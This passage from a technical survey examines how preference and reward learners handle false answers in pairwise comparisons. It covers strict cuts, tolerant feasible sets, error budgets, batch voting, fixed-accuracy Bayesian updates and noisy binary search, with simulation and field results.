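| Accurate, similar tastes | hierarchical Bayes | 0.418 | 0.446 |
| Accurate, varied tastes | analytic centre | 0.542 | 0.812 |
| Accurate, varied tastes | hierarchical Bayes | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Inaccurate, similar tastes | analytic centre | 1.103 | 1.012 |
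| Inaccurate, similar tastes | hierarchical Bayes | 1.033 | 0.964 |
| Inaccurate, varied tastes | analytic centre | 0.880 | 0.950 |
| Inaccurate, varied tastes | hierarchical Bayes | 0.928 | 0.883 |

With accurate respondents, polyhedral questions gave the lowest error in every case. Their error was about a third lower with the analytic centre but only 4–6% lower with hierarchical Bayes. With inaccurate respondents, polyhedral questions did worse than the best alternative in three of the four cases. The exception was the analytic centre with varied tastes, but the error there (0.880) was practically the same as the lowest error with hierarchical Bayes (0.883).

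The results with hierarchical Bayes show that a soft estimate doesn't fully correct for a false answer. The estimate doesn't rule out the true weight, but it still relies on questions chosen by the strict procedure. In the two-route example, every question after the first false answer has a threshold below 0.5. Under the fixed-accuracy model, answers to these questions can't distinguish a weight of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

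On average, real respondents fell between the two simulated conditions. The simulations set accuracy through the size of the weights, which was 0.5 for inaccurate respondents and 3.0 for accurate ones. In the business school survey it averaged 1.5 and ranged from 1.0 to 3.4. That survey could not show which way of choosing questions was best, because the school needed a single method for everyone. The 2004 paper suggested "fuzzy constraints" as a remedy, and the 2007 paper replaced the strict cut with a rule that keeps both sides and gives more weight to the side that matches the person's answer.

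Strict cuts also do badly when the reward is a neural network. Xie and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot on comparisons, 20% of which were false. Performance dropped significantly when the method treated every answer as a strict constraint, and much less when it allowed for a few false answers in each batch.

### Where strict constraints remain sound

This weakness matters only if answers can be false. Xie and colleagues got their answers from a computer program that compared trajectories by a known reward. In one set of tests they reversed none of the answers, and strict cutting did about as well as a standard method based on the logistic model. It scored 459 against 444 on the walking task and 135 against 107 on getting a humanoid to stand up, but 138 against 143 on swinging up a pole.

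*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) uses half-spaces for a different purpose, to check whether a robot's reward agrees with a human's. Strict constraints are appropriate here because the theory assumes that the robot being tested acts rationally on its own reward. A machine's answers suit strict constraints only if they follow from one fixed reward that the learner can represent. If the learner's reward model lacks a relevant feature, a program's answers can look as inconsistent as a person's.

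Strict constraints also suit facts that don't depend on anyone's answer. An analyst may know in advance that nobody prefers a blurry picture to a sharp one at the same price, and can add such facts to the 2004 procedure as extra inequalities. Strict constraints are also fairly safe when attentive people answer a few easy questions, because at an error rate of 1%, five answers are all true 95% of the time.

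For harder questions, a learner can check the answers by repeating each question and taking the majority. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses this strategy as a baseline for better ones and derives a lower bound on its chance of success. By direct calculation, if 10% of answers are wrong, asking each of 20 questions three times instead of once raises the chance that all 20 majorities are right from 12% to 57%. Asking each question seven times raises it to 95% but requires 140 answers instead of 20.

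Repeating a question and taking the majority answer works only if a person's errors are independent across repetitions, and even then it helps little when the options are nearly tied. At a 40% error rate, the majority of seven answers is still wrong 29% of the time, so repetition is most useful for the early questions, where a wrong cut to the feasible set does the most damage.

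## Feasible sets that tolerate some false answers

Repeating questions uses up a person's patience. A learner can instead relax the rule for deleting reward functions and keep any that contradicts at most k answers. With k = 0, this is the strict rule. The true reward function contradicts only the false answers, so the learner keeps it whenever the person gives no more than k of them.

### One permitted contradiction

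The five original answers about the two routes left a strict learner with an empty set. These answers divide the range of weights from 0 to 1 into six intervals, and all weights in an interval contradict the same answers.

| Weight w | Answers it contradicts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | quiet at 0.25, 0.375 and 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | quiet at 0.375 and 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | quiet at 0.6 | 1 |
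| 0.5 to 0.6 | fast at 0.5, quiet at 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | fast at 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | fast at 0.5 and 0.8 | 2 |

With k = 1, two separate intervals remain feasible, 0.375 to 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.8, and the upper one contains the true weight of 0.7. The tolerant learner thus keeps both possible repairs.

Tolerating a false answer leaves a larger set that is harder to use. The surviving weights cover 0.325 of the range, whereas five true answers would have left only 0.2. The set is also no longer convex, because a mixture of two surviving weights may not survive. Its average, 0.599, lies in the gap between the intervals and contradicts two answers, so a robot that needs a single estimate has to pick one of the intervals. One more question can rule out the wrong interval. If the robot offers a detour of t = 0.55 and the person truthfully chooses the quiet route, the lower interval contradicts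 a second answer and is eliminated. If that answer is false too, the upper interval is eliminated instead, even though it contains the true weight.

Deleting a wrong weight now takes k + 1 contradictions, so the learner must ask more questions. Suppose it must find one value among a million. Twenty comparisons are enough if every answer is correct. If at most one of n answers may be false, each value is compatible with n + 1 patterns of answers. Only 2ⁿ patterns exist, so the learner needs at least 25 questions to tell the million values apart. With up to two false answers, it needs at least 29.

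That takes little computation, but k is rarely that small. At an error rate of 20%, fifty answers include ten false ones on average, and the learner needs k = 15 to keep the true reward in the feasible set with at least 95% probability.

### Why the fewest contradictions are hard to find

The learner can count contradictions interval by interval when there is only one weight. With many weights, the tolerant set is a union of polyhedra, one for each choice of k answers to ignore. Linear programming can check each polyhedron quickly, but there may be too many to check them all. Twenty answers with k = 2 give 190 choices, fifty answers with k = 5 give about 2.1 million, and fifty with k = 10 give about 10 billion.

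A learner that doesn't know k might look for the weights that contradict the fewest answers, a task called minimum disagreement. Johnson and Preparata proved in 1978 that this task is NP-hard when the number of features can grow. They studied the equivalent geometric problem of finding the hemisphere that contains the most points from a given list. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the numbers of answers and features, although checking whether some weights satisfy all the answers can be done in polynomial time.

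In the example, part of the difficulty is that a small change in w usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count gives a search no direction to follow. A search that starts at 0.4 and never accepts a worse count will also stay in the lower interval, because values of w between 0.5 and 0.6 contradict more answers than values in the interval on either side.

Integer programming, which optimises over yes-or-no variables, can still handle many survey-sized problems. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes how Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) used it to allow for some false answers. Each answer has a yes-or-no variable that can reverse its inequality, and a constraint limits the number of reversals.

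### Slack variables

There is an easier problem that resembles minimum disagreement. Instead of counting contradictions, the learner measures how large they are. Let ψⱼ be the features of the option the person chose in question j minus those of the option they rejected. Each answer gets a slack variable ξⱼ, which is zero or positive, and the constraint becomes

w · ψⱼ ≥ m − ξⱼ

where m is a margin, the reward gap that the learner would like to see in favour of every chosen option. The learner then looks for the weights that minimise

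½‖w‖² + C(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₙ)

This is the support vector machine, a standard classification method, applied to feature differences. The constant C sets how much the slack counts relative to the size of the weights. An answer needs no slack if its gap is at least m, and below that the slack grows linearly as the gap shrinks. The expression is convex, so a search that keeps moving downhill reaches the best value. With m = 1, every contradicted answer needs a slack of at least 1, so the total slack is at least the number of contradictions. The margin also rules out the useless solution of setting every weight to zero, which would otherwise satisfy every answer without slack because every gap would be zero.

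The solution to the easier problem can differ from the solution to the original one. In the two-route example, the range from 0 to 1 already fixes the scale, so the margin can be zero and the ½‖w‖² term can be dropped. At the true weight of 0.7, only the false answer needs slack, for a total of 0.2. The total reaches its minimum of 0.1 at every weight between 0.5 and 0.6. The slack method therefore selects exactly the gap that the k = 1 rule deleted, because two small contradictions need less total slack than one larger one. With a margin of 0.1, all weights from 0.475 to 0.7 tie for the minimum, and the true weight is at the upper end of that range.

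### Budgets for the size of errors

Vayanos and colleagues study decisions such as how a city should allocate scarce housing among homeless people, where an agency can compare two policies but cannot write down its full preferences. As in preference robust optimisation, they look for the recommendation with the best worst case. A person's preference for A over B gives the constraint w · ψ > −ε, where ε is the error in that answer. The errors across all questions may add up to at most Γ.

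For the five answers about routes, a budget of Γ = 0.2 keeps every weight from 0.4 to 0.7. The feasible set here is a single interval, and in general it remains a convex polyhedron, which suits the paper's optimisation methods. The true weight is only just included, because the false answer had a gap of 0.2, equal to the budget. If Γ is below 0.1, the set is empty.

Bertsimas and O'Hair limit how many answers may be false but not how large each error is. Vayanos and colleagues instead limit the total size of the errors. They argue that limiting the number is too conservative because it allows for large errors that people are unlikely to make, whereas limiting the total size allows false answers only when a person "marginally" prefers one option.

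That reasoning fits the evidence that errors are concentrated on near-ties, but not the evidence on lapses. If the person in the example had absent-mindedly chosen the fast route at t = 0.1, the true weight would have needed an error of 0.6, three times the budget. A limit on the number of false answers would have counted this as only one. People also get 1–8% of easy questions wrong, so a budget that limits only the size of errors will sometimes exclude the true weights.

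Someone also has to choose Γ. If each option's reward carries normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, Vayanos and colleagues suggest

Γ = 2σ√K · erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

for K questions and a desired probability p that the errors stay within the budget (erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which describes the normal curve). For ten questions and p = 0.9 this gives about 5.7σ. The formula grows with the square root of K because it lets positive and negative noise cancel. The budget adds up only positive errors, though, and their total grows roughly in proportion to K if the questions stay equally hard. The formula therefore suits the paper's surveys of about ten questions better than much longer ones.

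In simulations, the method gave better worst-case recommendations than earlier ones. It chooses questions by how much they improve the final recommendation, not by how much they shrink the feasible set. Vayanos and colleagues prove that, under this worst-case criterion, asking questions doesn't improve the guaranteed utility at all if every blend of two available decisions is also available. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) applies the method on an online marketplace for paid tasks, with questions about prioritising COVID-19 patients, and again uses Γ as the limit on inconsistency.

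### Voting in batches

Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting, the method of Xie and colleagues, applies a limit on number to neural reward functions. The learner collects answers in batches, usually of N = 10. Each answer in a batch gives one vote to every reward function that agrees with it. A reward function survives if it gets at least

(1 − γ)N votes, rounded down

where γ, the conservativeness level, is the largest share of false answers that the designer expects in any batch. With γ = 0 a reward needs all ten votes, and with γ = 0.2 it needs eight. It also has to pass every batch, because the new feasible set is the overlap of the old one with the batch's survivors. If the five answers about routes form one batch and γ = 0.2, a weight needs four votes, which leaves the same two intervals as k = 1.

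Under the lemma for strict cutting, where γ = 0, one false answer permanently removes the true reward. A second lemma shows that when γ is larger and no batch has more false answers than allowed, the true reward always stays in the feasible set, because it agrees with every true answer and those answers alone give it enough votes. In the simplest case, one answer in a batch of three is false, so requiring three votes removes the true reward but requiring two keeps it. The learner doesn't need to identify the false answers, which is presumably why Xie and colleagues call the method "error agnostic" in their conference slides.

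The limit on false answers applies to each batch separately. Over 120 batches of ten with γ = 0.2, the true reward can remain in the feasible set despite 240 false answers if no batch contains more than two.

However, the second lemma guarantees only that the true reward stays in the set, which would also hold for a rule that never deleted anything. Xie and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of questions needed to reach a given accuracy, but the proof assumes that every surviving reward fits every answer, which is true only for γ = 0. There is no such proof for larger γ, and they expect that raising γ will require more questions because each batch removes less of the set.

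### Simulated robots with reversed answers

Xie and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks. As before, a program gave the answers, and the experimenters reversed a random selection of them in each batch. The baseline used the same planner but trained three reward networks instead of 16, using the logistic model to fit them to all the answers so far. The table shows average returns over five runs (higher is better). The last column gives the return when the planner uses the true reward.

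| Task and method | 0% false | 10% | 20% | 30% | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole, baseline | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 | 149 |
| Swinging up a pole, batch cutting | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 | 149 |
| Walking, baseline | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 | 473 |
| Walking, batch cutting | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 | 473 |
| Humanoid standing up, baseline | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 | 210 |
| Humanoid standing up, batch cutting | 135 | 148 | 118 | 107 | 210 |

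At 30% false answers, batch cutting kept 79–91% of its error-free return and the baseline kept 30–65%. The difference is largest on the pole task, where the baseline also used its steepest logistic curve, with a coefficient of 10 instead of 3. A steep curve gives a false answer at a large gap almost zero probability, so the network has to change its reward estimates a lot to fit one. This may partly explain the baseline's large drop in return on that task.

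In the other three tasks, a four-legged robot had to stand on its hind legs and a robot hand had to turn a cube or a model of a bunny. The researchers tested each task with 0% and 20% false answers, and batch cutting beat the baseline at both rates. On the four-legged robot, false answers lowered the return by similar amounts, from −44 to −76 with batch cutting and from −62 to −101 with the baseline. Some of batch cutting's advantage at 20% therefore does not come from tolerating errors.

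Part of the stability in the table may come from asking 50–60% more questions when some answers were false. For the pole task, the researchers planned 50 batches without errors and 80 with 20% false answers. For walking, they planned 80 and 120.

In the main runs, γ equalled the true share of false answers. This gave batch cutting information that the baseline could not use, because a plain logistic model has no parameter for errors that occur regardless of the reward gap. A logistic baseline with a fixed lapse rate would have been a fairer comparison.

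In the walking test where strict cutting did badly, 20% of the answers were false, and setting γ to 0.3 did little harm. A designer who doesn't know the error rate can apparently guess somewhat too high without much harm, although the evidence comes from one task.

### When a batch exceeds its budget

The experimenters set the share of reversed answers batch by batch, so a rate of 20% meant exactly two false answers in each batch of ten. People's errors aren't spread this evenly. If each answer is independently false with probability 20%, a batch of ten will often contain three or more false ones. The table shows, for batches of ten, how often the true reward would fail the vote and how often an unrelated reward, one that agrees with each answer half the time, would pass.

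| γ | Votes needed | Truth fails, 10% errors | Truth fails, 20% errors | Unrelated reward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 65% | 89% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 26% | 62% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 7% | 32% | 5.5% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 1.3% | 12% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 62% |

With γ set to the true error rate of 20%, the true reward would survive five batches only 14% of the time and would almost never survive 120. Raising γ to 0.5 would make it far more likely to survive, but most unrelated rewards would then pass each batch too. At realistic error rates, no setting of γ lets small batches both keep the true reward and rule out wrong ones over a long series.

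Larger batches help because the share of false answers varies less between them. In a batch of 100 with an error rate of 20% and γ = 0.3, the true reward fails about 0.6% of the time and an unrelated reward passes about 0.004% of the time. Xie and colleagues tried batches of 5, 10, 15 and 20 on the walking task and found similar performance, but their test could not show this benefit if every batch contained a fixed share of false answers. The drawback of a larger batch is that the learner must choose all its questions before making the next cut.

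### Soft votes inside a hard method

A program cannot list every neural network that passes the vote, so it searches for some by gradient training. A vote that jumps from 0 to 1 has zero gradient on either side of the jump, so it cannot guide the training. Xie and colleagues therefore replace it during the search with the logistic curve, using a coefficient α in place of β. With α = 5, the value for most of the tasks, a reward gap of 0.1 in favour of the person's answer counts as 0.62 of a vote, and a gap of 0.1 against it counts as 0.38. A second S-shaped curve turns each batch's total into a score between 0 and 1, and training maximises the product of these scores. The program then applies the strict count to the resulting networks and replaces those that fail with copies of the survivors plus a little random noise.

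The method is therefore already partly soft, but unlike ordinary logistic training, it limits how much one answer can matter. The logistic loss keeps growing as a network contradicts an answer by a wider gap, so a false answer to an easy question can have a large influence. In batch cutting, each answer counts for at most one vote, and once a batch has more votes than it needs, the remaining contradictions have almost no effect. This limit may explain the good results at least as well as the lemma does, since it works even when a batch exceeds its budget. A learner could keep the limit without the cut-off by retaining every reward and weighting it by the number of answers it agrees with.

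## Up-weighting the preferred side by a fixed factor

Weighting every reward by the number of answers it agrees with is what the fixed-accuracy model amounts to. If a person picks the better option with the same probability p in every comparison, Bayes' rule gives a simple update after each answer:

1. Multiply the probability of every weight on the preferred side by p.
2. Multiply the probability of every other weight by 1 − p.
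3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

As long as p is below 1, no weight reaches zero, so a false answer makes the true reward less likely but can't rule it out.

### Counting agreements

If a weight agrees with a of the n answers so far, these steps multiply its prior by

pᵃ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵃ

before rescaling. Only the number of agreements matters, not which answers they were. An answer that separates two weights shifts the odds between them by p/(1 − p), which is 9 for p = 0.9, 4 for p = 0.8 and 1.5 for p = 0.6.

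The table applies this to the five original answers about the two routes, with p = 0.9 and a uniform prior. The last column adds a sixth answer, in which the person truthfully chooses the quiet route at t = 0.55.

| Weight w | Agreements out of 5 | Factor | Share after 5 answers | Share after 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 2 | 0.0008 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 3 | 0.0073 | 3.7% | 0.6% |
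| 0.375 to 0.5 | 4 | 0.0656 | 33.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.0073 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.0656 | 53.3% | 81.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 3 | 0.0073 | 5.9% | 9.1% |

After five answers, the interval containing the true weight of 0.7 has a posterior probability of 53%, and its rival has 33%. Both agree with four of the answers, so the true interval leads only because it is wider, and a different prior could remove that lead. The sixth answer multiplies the odds in its favor by 9, which settles the choice between the two for practical purposes, and the posterior average is then 0.70. If the sixth answer had been false, the true interval would have dropped to 13%, and a single true answer to the same question would have brought it back to 53%.

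With p = 1, the second step multiplies by zero and the update becomes the hard constraint, so these five answers rule out every weight. As p approaches 1, the posterior concentrates on the two intervals that each contradict one answer, with probabilities approaching 62% and 38%. A tolerant learner with k = 1 keeps the same two intervals, but this update doesn't require choosing k.

Under a uniform prior, the most probable weights are those that contradict the fewest comparisons, for any p between 1/2 and 1. Finding them is therefore the same NP-hard problem as before. The value of p only determines how strongly the posterior favours them.

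Over many answers, small differences in the count become decisive. Suppose a person gives 50 answers, ten of them false. The true reward matches 40 answers, and an unrelated reward matches about 25. With p = 0.8, the odds in favour of the true reward are 4¹⁵, or about a billion to one. Rewards similar to the true one are much harder to rule out, because few questions distinguish them from it.

### Bisection that can turn back

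Information theorists studied this update before it was used in preference learning. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* traces it to Horstein, who worked on sending messages over a noisy channel when the sender can see what the receiver got. Each question in Horstein's procedure splits the posterior probability in half, whereas a strict learner's question splits the surviving interval in half. Bayes' rule then updates the probabilities using the answer.

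With the two routes, p = 0.9 and a false first answer, the procedure runs as follows.

| Threshold t | Answer | Probability that w is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fast (false) | 10% |
| 0.28 | quiet (true) | 18% |
| 0.40 | quiet (true) | 32% |
| 0.47 | quiet (true) | 58% |
| 0.57 | quiet (true) | 92% |
| 0.76 | fast (true) | 85% |

The run of "quiet" answers below 0.5 makes the first answer look doubtful. The fifth question returns to the side that a strict learner would never revisit. After six answers, the interval from 0.57 to 0.76 contains 72% of the probability.

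*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* extends this method to many weights, where a question that exactly halves the probability may not exist. Suppose there are N candidate rewards, answers are false at a rate of at most e, and the learner assumes an error rate of b. If b is greater than e and below one half, the chance of picking a wrong candidate after n questions is at most N exp(−λn). For half-spaces,

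λ = ¼ (1 − b(1 − e)/(1 − b) − e(1 − b)/b)

The condition on b explains why a designer who is unsure of the error rate should overestimate it. Suppose 20% of answers are false but the learner assumes 10%. On a question that separates the truth from all its rivals, a true answer divides the odds against the truth by 9 and a false one multiplies them by 9. The average factor is 0.8/9 + 0.2 × 9, or about 1.9, so the expected odds against the truth rise. The typical outcome still favours the truth, but occasional runs of false answers raise the odds against it so much that the proof fails. If the learner assumes 30%, the average factor is about 0.81 and the expected odds against the truth fall.

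These guarantees are loose. To find one value in a million with at most a 5% chance of error, when 10% of answers are false, the formula gives 169 questions with the best choice of b. Asking each of 20 bisecting questions seven times takes only 140, by the direct calculation given earlier. Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri (2013), in *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning*, show that noisy generalised binary search is not optimal in general. They instead choose the question whose answer best distinguishes each candidate from the average of all the others. For the same one-weight problem, their bound is about 114 questions on average. A lower bound from *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) is roughly 36, since an answer that is right 90% of the time gives just over half a bit of information. The number needed lies between these two bounds, compared with 20 when no answer is false.

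### A mixture of polyhedra

In 2007, Toubia and colleagues used the fixed-accuracy model to repair their polyhedral surveys. Their respondents choose among several products, so the model gives the best product probability p and divides the remaining probability equally among the others.

With two options, a person who is right 90% of the time can also be described as someone who answers correctly 80% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. After one answer that halves the feasible set, the posterior is therefore a mixture, with weight 0.8 on a uniform distribution over the preferred half and weight 0.2 on the distribution before the answer.

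Each further answer may likewise count or be ignored. After q answers there are 2^q combinations, and each leaves a polyhedron defined by the answers that count. Five answers about the two routes give 32 combinations, and sixteen give 65,536. Of the 32, eight contain both "fast at 0.5" and "quiet at 0.6", which contradict each other, so 24 remain.

The survey method needs this expansion into polyhedra because it chooses questions by the centre and longest axis of the feasible set. The update doesn't need it, since a learner can count agreements for any given weight in one pass through the answers. A mixture has no obvious centre or axis, so Toubia and colleagues take a weighted average of the polyhedra's analytic centres and find the direction that best matches all their longest axes, again weighted. They process the most probable polyhedra first and stop after one second in a live survey,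 or ten seconds in a simulation. The polyhedra's weights are also approximate, because their formula assumes that each answer divides the set into equal parts.

The simulations followed the design of the 2004 study, but with eight questions per respondent instead of 16. The answers again came from the logistic model, so the fixed-accuracy learner's model of the respondent was wrong, as it would be with real people. The table shows the error in the estimated weights (lower is better). "Soft" is the fixed-accuracy model with a uniform prior.

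| Respondents | Strict questions, strict estimate | Soft questions, strict estimate | Strict questions, soft estimate | Soft questions, soft estimate | Soft questions, hierarchical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate, varied tastes | 0.778 | 0.759 | 0.648 | 0.645 | 0.586 |
| Inaccurate, similar tastes | 0.877 | 0.837 | 0.708 | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| Accurate, varied tastes | 0.680 | 0.665 | 0.613 | 0.620 | 0.487 |
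| Accurate, similar tastes | 0.702 | 0.677 | 0.623 | 0.633 | 0.438 |

Most of the gain comes from softening the estimate. With strict questions, a soft estimate lowers the error by 17–19% for inaccurate respondents and by 10–11% for accurate ones. Softening the questions while keeping a strict estimate lowers it by only 2–5%, and once the estimate is soft, softening the questions too makes almost no difference. Across all four estimation methods, soft questions were significantly better than strict ones in 9 of 16 comparisons and never significantly worse. Eight questions may be too few for the choice of questions to matter much, since few remain for a false cut to affect.

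Hierarchical Bayes, which assumes logistic errors and uses information from other respondents, gave the lowest errors throughout. Its advantage doesn't prove that the logistic curve is better, because the simulated answers followed that curve and the fixed-accuracy estimates in the table used only each person's own answers.

The result depended little on the assumed accuracy. In a separate simulation, the error stayed nearly flat over a wide range of p and rose only when p came close to 0.3, which is almost random choice among several products, or close to 1.

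### Two thousand wine buyers

Toubia and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 2,255 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Winemakers wanted to know whether Americans would accept screw caps on good wine. Each person answered two sets of 12 questions about wines that differed in closure, type, origin, winery and price. In each set, one method generated the first ten questions, and the last two were random.

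After some unrelated tasks, people ranked six cases of wine, each worth $100. Most participants had a real stake in the ranking because they had a 1 in 200 chance of winning a case they had ranked highly. Participants in Australia did not, because the law there ruled out alcohol as a prize. The researchers scored each method by the correlation between this ranking and the one its estimates predicted.

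The experiment, with 1,728 people, compared soft polyhedral questions with a fixed design tuned to an average respondent. The soft questions gave higher correlations in Australia (0.498 against 0.470), New Zealand (0.457 against 0.411) and the larger American panel (0.282 against 0.270), but a lower one in the smaller American panel (0.373 against 0.385). The overall difference fell just short of significance at the 5% level.

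In a different group of 527 people, strict polyhedral questions did better than a standard balanced design (0.468 against 0.430). The study therefore gives some evidence that adapting questions to the individual helps, but it was not designed to compare soft questions with strict ones. The only direct comparison came from a programming error that assigned 204 Australians to both polyhedral methods. The soft questions did better, but the difference was not significant.

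Comparing the estimates is more useful, because the researchers could apply every estimation method to the same answers. The average correlation was 0.350 for the strict estimate, 0.366 for the fixed-accuracy estimate and 0.411 for hierarchical Bayes. The gain from strict to fixed accuracy was not significant overall (p = 0.30), but it was on the larger American panel, where the correlation rose from 0.243 to 0.279. These gains are much smaller than the simulations suggested. However, a correlation with six ranked items is noisy, and it measures how well a method predicts behaviour. Those predictions can be poor even when the estimated weights are good.

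### Routes instead of weights

Wilde and colleagues want to find a good route for an industrial robot, and many different weights lead to the same route. Their 2019 method therefore divides the space of weights into equivalence regions, each containing all the weights for which a particular route is best. The learner keeps one probability per region. In the two-route example, if the robot will only ever face detours of 0.4 and 0.65, weights of 0.7 and 0.9 lead to the same routes, so the learner doesn't need to distinguish them.

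After each answer, the learner multiplies a region's probability by p if the region lies entirely on the preferred side and by 1 − p if it lies entirely on the other. A region that straddles the boundary gets a factor of one half, since the answer is ambiguous for it. If the true region straddles most of the boundaries, its probability keeps falling relative to that of regions entirely on the preferred side, and the researchers observed slow progress in such cases.

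They also prove that the method eventually finds the best route. Suppose a person compares the best route with one rival n times and chooses correctly k times. If the learner assumes an accuracy of p̂ and starts from even odds, the probability it gives the better route is

1 / (1 + (p̂/(1 − p̂))ⁿ⁻²ᵏ)

With seven correct answers out of ten, this probability is 99.98% for p̂ = 0.9 and 84% for p̂ = 0.6. If the person's true accuracy is above one half, k exceeds n/2 in the long run, so the exponent goes to minus infinity and the probability goes to 1. This holds even if p̂ is wrong, as long as it is also above one half. If a person reliably gets one pair wrong, the learner becomes just as certain of the worse route by the same formula.

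The proof assumes that the learner keeps asking questions that separate the best route from each rival, and it does not show how quickly the learner converges. It also assumes a complete list of regions, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of traffic rules, and counting them is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP-complete problem. In practice, the learner uses a sample of regions.

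For the simulations, volunteers drew traffic rules on the map of a real industrial facility, which gave three specifications with 26, 41 and 52 constraints. A program answered the learner's questions. The researchers ran 180 trials of 30 questions each to compare two ways of choosing questions. Their method picks the question with the largest expected fall in the sum of the regions' probabilities before rescaling. The baseline, from Sadigh and colleagues' 2017 work on learning rewards, picks the question with the largest expected fall in the volume of weights.

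When 10% of answers were false regardless of how much the routes differed, the new method gave the true region a probability of about 0.6 or more in 80% of trials, while the baseline reached 0.5 in fewer than 45%. When 20% were false, the success rates fell to 42% for the new method and 20% for the baseline. The new method also did better, by 70% to 40%, when the simulated person's errors depended on how much the routes differed. Regions vary greatly in size, so a question can remove a large volume of weights without ruling out many routes.

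Another simulation tested what happens when the learner assumes the wrong p. The simulated person was right 70% or 85% of the time, and the learner's assumed value was correct, 0.1 too high, or 0.1 too low. The error made very little difference in any of the four combinations of accuracy and specification. This fits the update rule, since changing p doesn't alter which weights have the most agreements. However, each combination had only 20 trials for each assumed value, so moderate differences could have gone unnoticed. The person's true accuracy mattered far more. At 70%, the learner made little progress on the largest specification in 20 questions.

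All of these answers came from programs, and the researchers wrote that user studies were still needed. Their next study, *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020), involved 31 people, but its learner used strict half-spaces. Participants accepted routes that broke some of their own rules, and the robot's tasks became 14% faster on average. This result supports asking people to compare routes, but the study did not test the fixed-accuracy update with people.

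### Why shrinking the surviving mass can fail

A strict learner does well by asking the question expected to delete the most probability. If no answers are false, this greedy rule, called generalised binary search, needs at most a logarithmic factor more questions than the best possible strategy. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows that this guarantee can fail when answers contain errors.

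The argument turns a problem with errors into one without. Suppose the learner knows that exactly one of five answers will be false. It can replace each candidate reward with five copies, one for each answer that might be false. Each copy predicts all five answers with certainty, so each answer deletes the copies that predicted otherwise. But the learner only wants to know which reward is right, and the greedy rule counts every deleted copy equally, whether deleting it helps identify the right reward or only the false answer.

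An extreme example shows how many questions this can waste. Take n equally likely candidates, of which the first n − 1 belong to one group and the last forms a group of its own. Each question tests whether one particular candidate is the true one. Asking about the last candidate immediately reveals which group contains the true one. But the greedy rule gives all n questions the same score, because each is expected to delete the same amount of probability. It may go through the candidates in order and need about n/2 questions on average, or 500 for a thousand candidates.

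Golovin and colleagues' remedy, equivalence-class edge cutting, draws a line between every two candidates in different groups and weights it by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a line if it rules out the candidate at either end, and the learner asks the question expected to cut the most weight. In the extreme example, asking about the last candidate cuts every line, so the learner asks about it first. In general, the expected number of questions is at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the smallest possible, where p_min is the smallest prior probability of any candidate, including the copies. For a thousand equally likely candidates, this factor is about 15.

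The two-route example has a milder version of the problem. After the five original answers, the question that splits the posterior in half is t = 0.635, which lies inside the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. Part of its value comes from narrowing that interval. If the robot only needs to know which of the two likely intervals is right, t = 0.55 is the better question, although it splits the probability 39% to 61%. Under the equivalence regions of Wilde and colleagues, a question similarly gets no credit for separating weights that lead to the same route.

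Golovin and colleagues also simulated people choosing between gambles, and tried to identify which of four economic theories each simulated person followed. Generalised binary search did significantly worse than asking random questions. A fast approximation to edge cutting did best when the theories' parameters were known, but no longer beat a standard information measure when they were unknown. The simulated people erred more often on close choices, which may explain why binary search did poorly, because a person may answer a question almost at random even when it seems to divide the candidates evenly.

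These failures don't contradict the guarantees for noisy bisection. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* assumes that the learner can repeat a question and get an independent answer each time, and can choose freely among a rich set of questions. Golovin and colleagues allow each question only once, with an answer that may be fixed in advance. A person who makes the same mistake every time is closer to their setting.

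### One accuracy for every question

The fixed-accuracy model's main practical advantage is that it needs no scale for the reward. It uses only the sign of the reward gap, so measuring delays in seconds instead of minutes does not affect it. Wilde and colleagues, however, had to tune the baseline's error model by hand for each scenario to get about 90% accuracy, because its error rate depended on the size of the gaps.

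The model also limits the harm that any one wrong answer can do. With p = 0.9, absent-mindedly choosing a terrible route shifts the odds toward the wrong weights by a factor of 9, the same as a mistake between two similar routes. One correct answer that separates the same weights cancels the error. The model is therefore well suited to the lapses people make on easy questions.

The same limit also slows learning when the answers are correct. If all five original answers about the routes had been true, a strict learner would have ruled out every value of w outside the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. The fixed-accuracy learner with p = 0.9 would have given that interval a probability of only 85%. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that a constant error rate may make poor use of accurate feedback.

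At near-ties the model has the opposite fault and gives answers too much weight. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) gives the example of searching for the dose of a substance that kills half a population, where tests near that dose have almost random outcomes. Suppose the robot asks about t = 0.7 to decide between weights of 0.69 and 0.71. The fixed-accuracy model shifts the odds by a factor of 9, whereas a logistic model with β = 10 would shift them by a factor of only 1.1. Since bisection soon leads to near-ties, the posterior can become far narrower than the answers justify.

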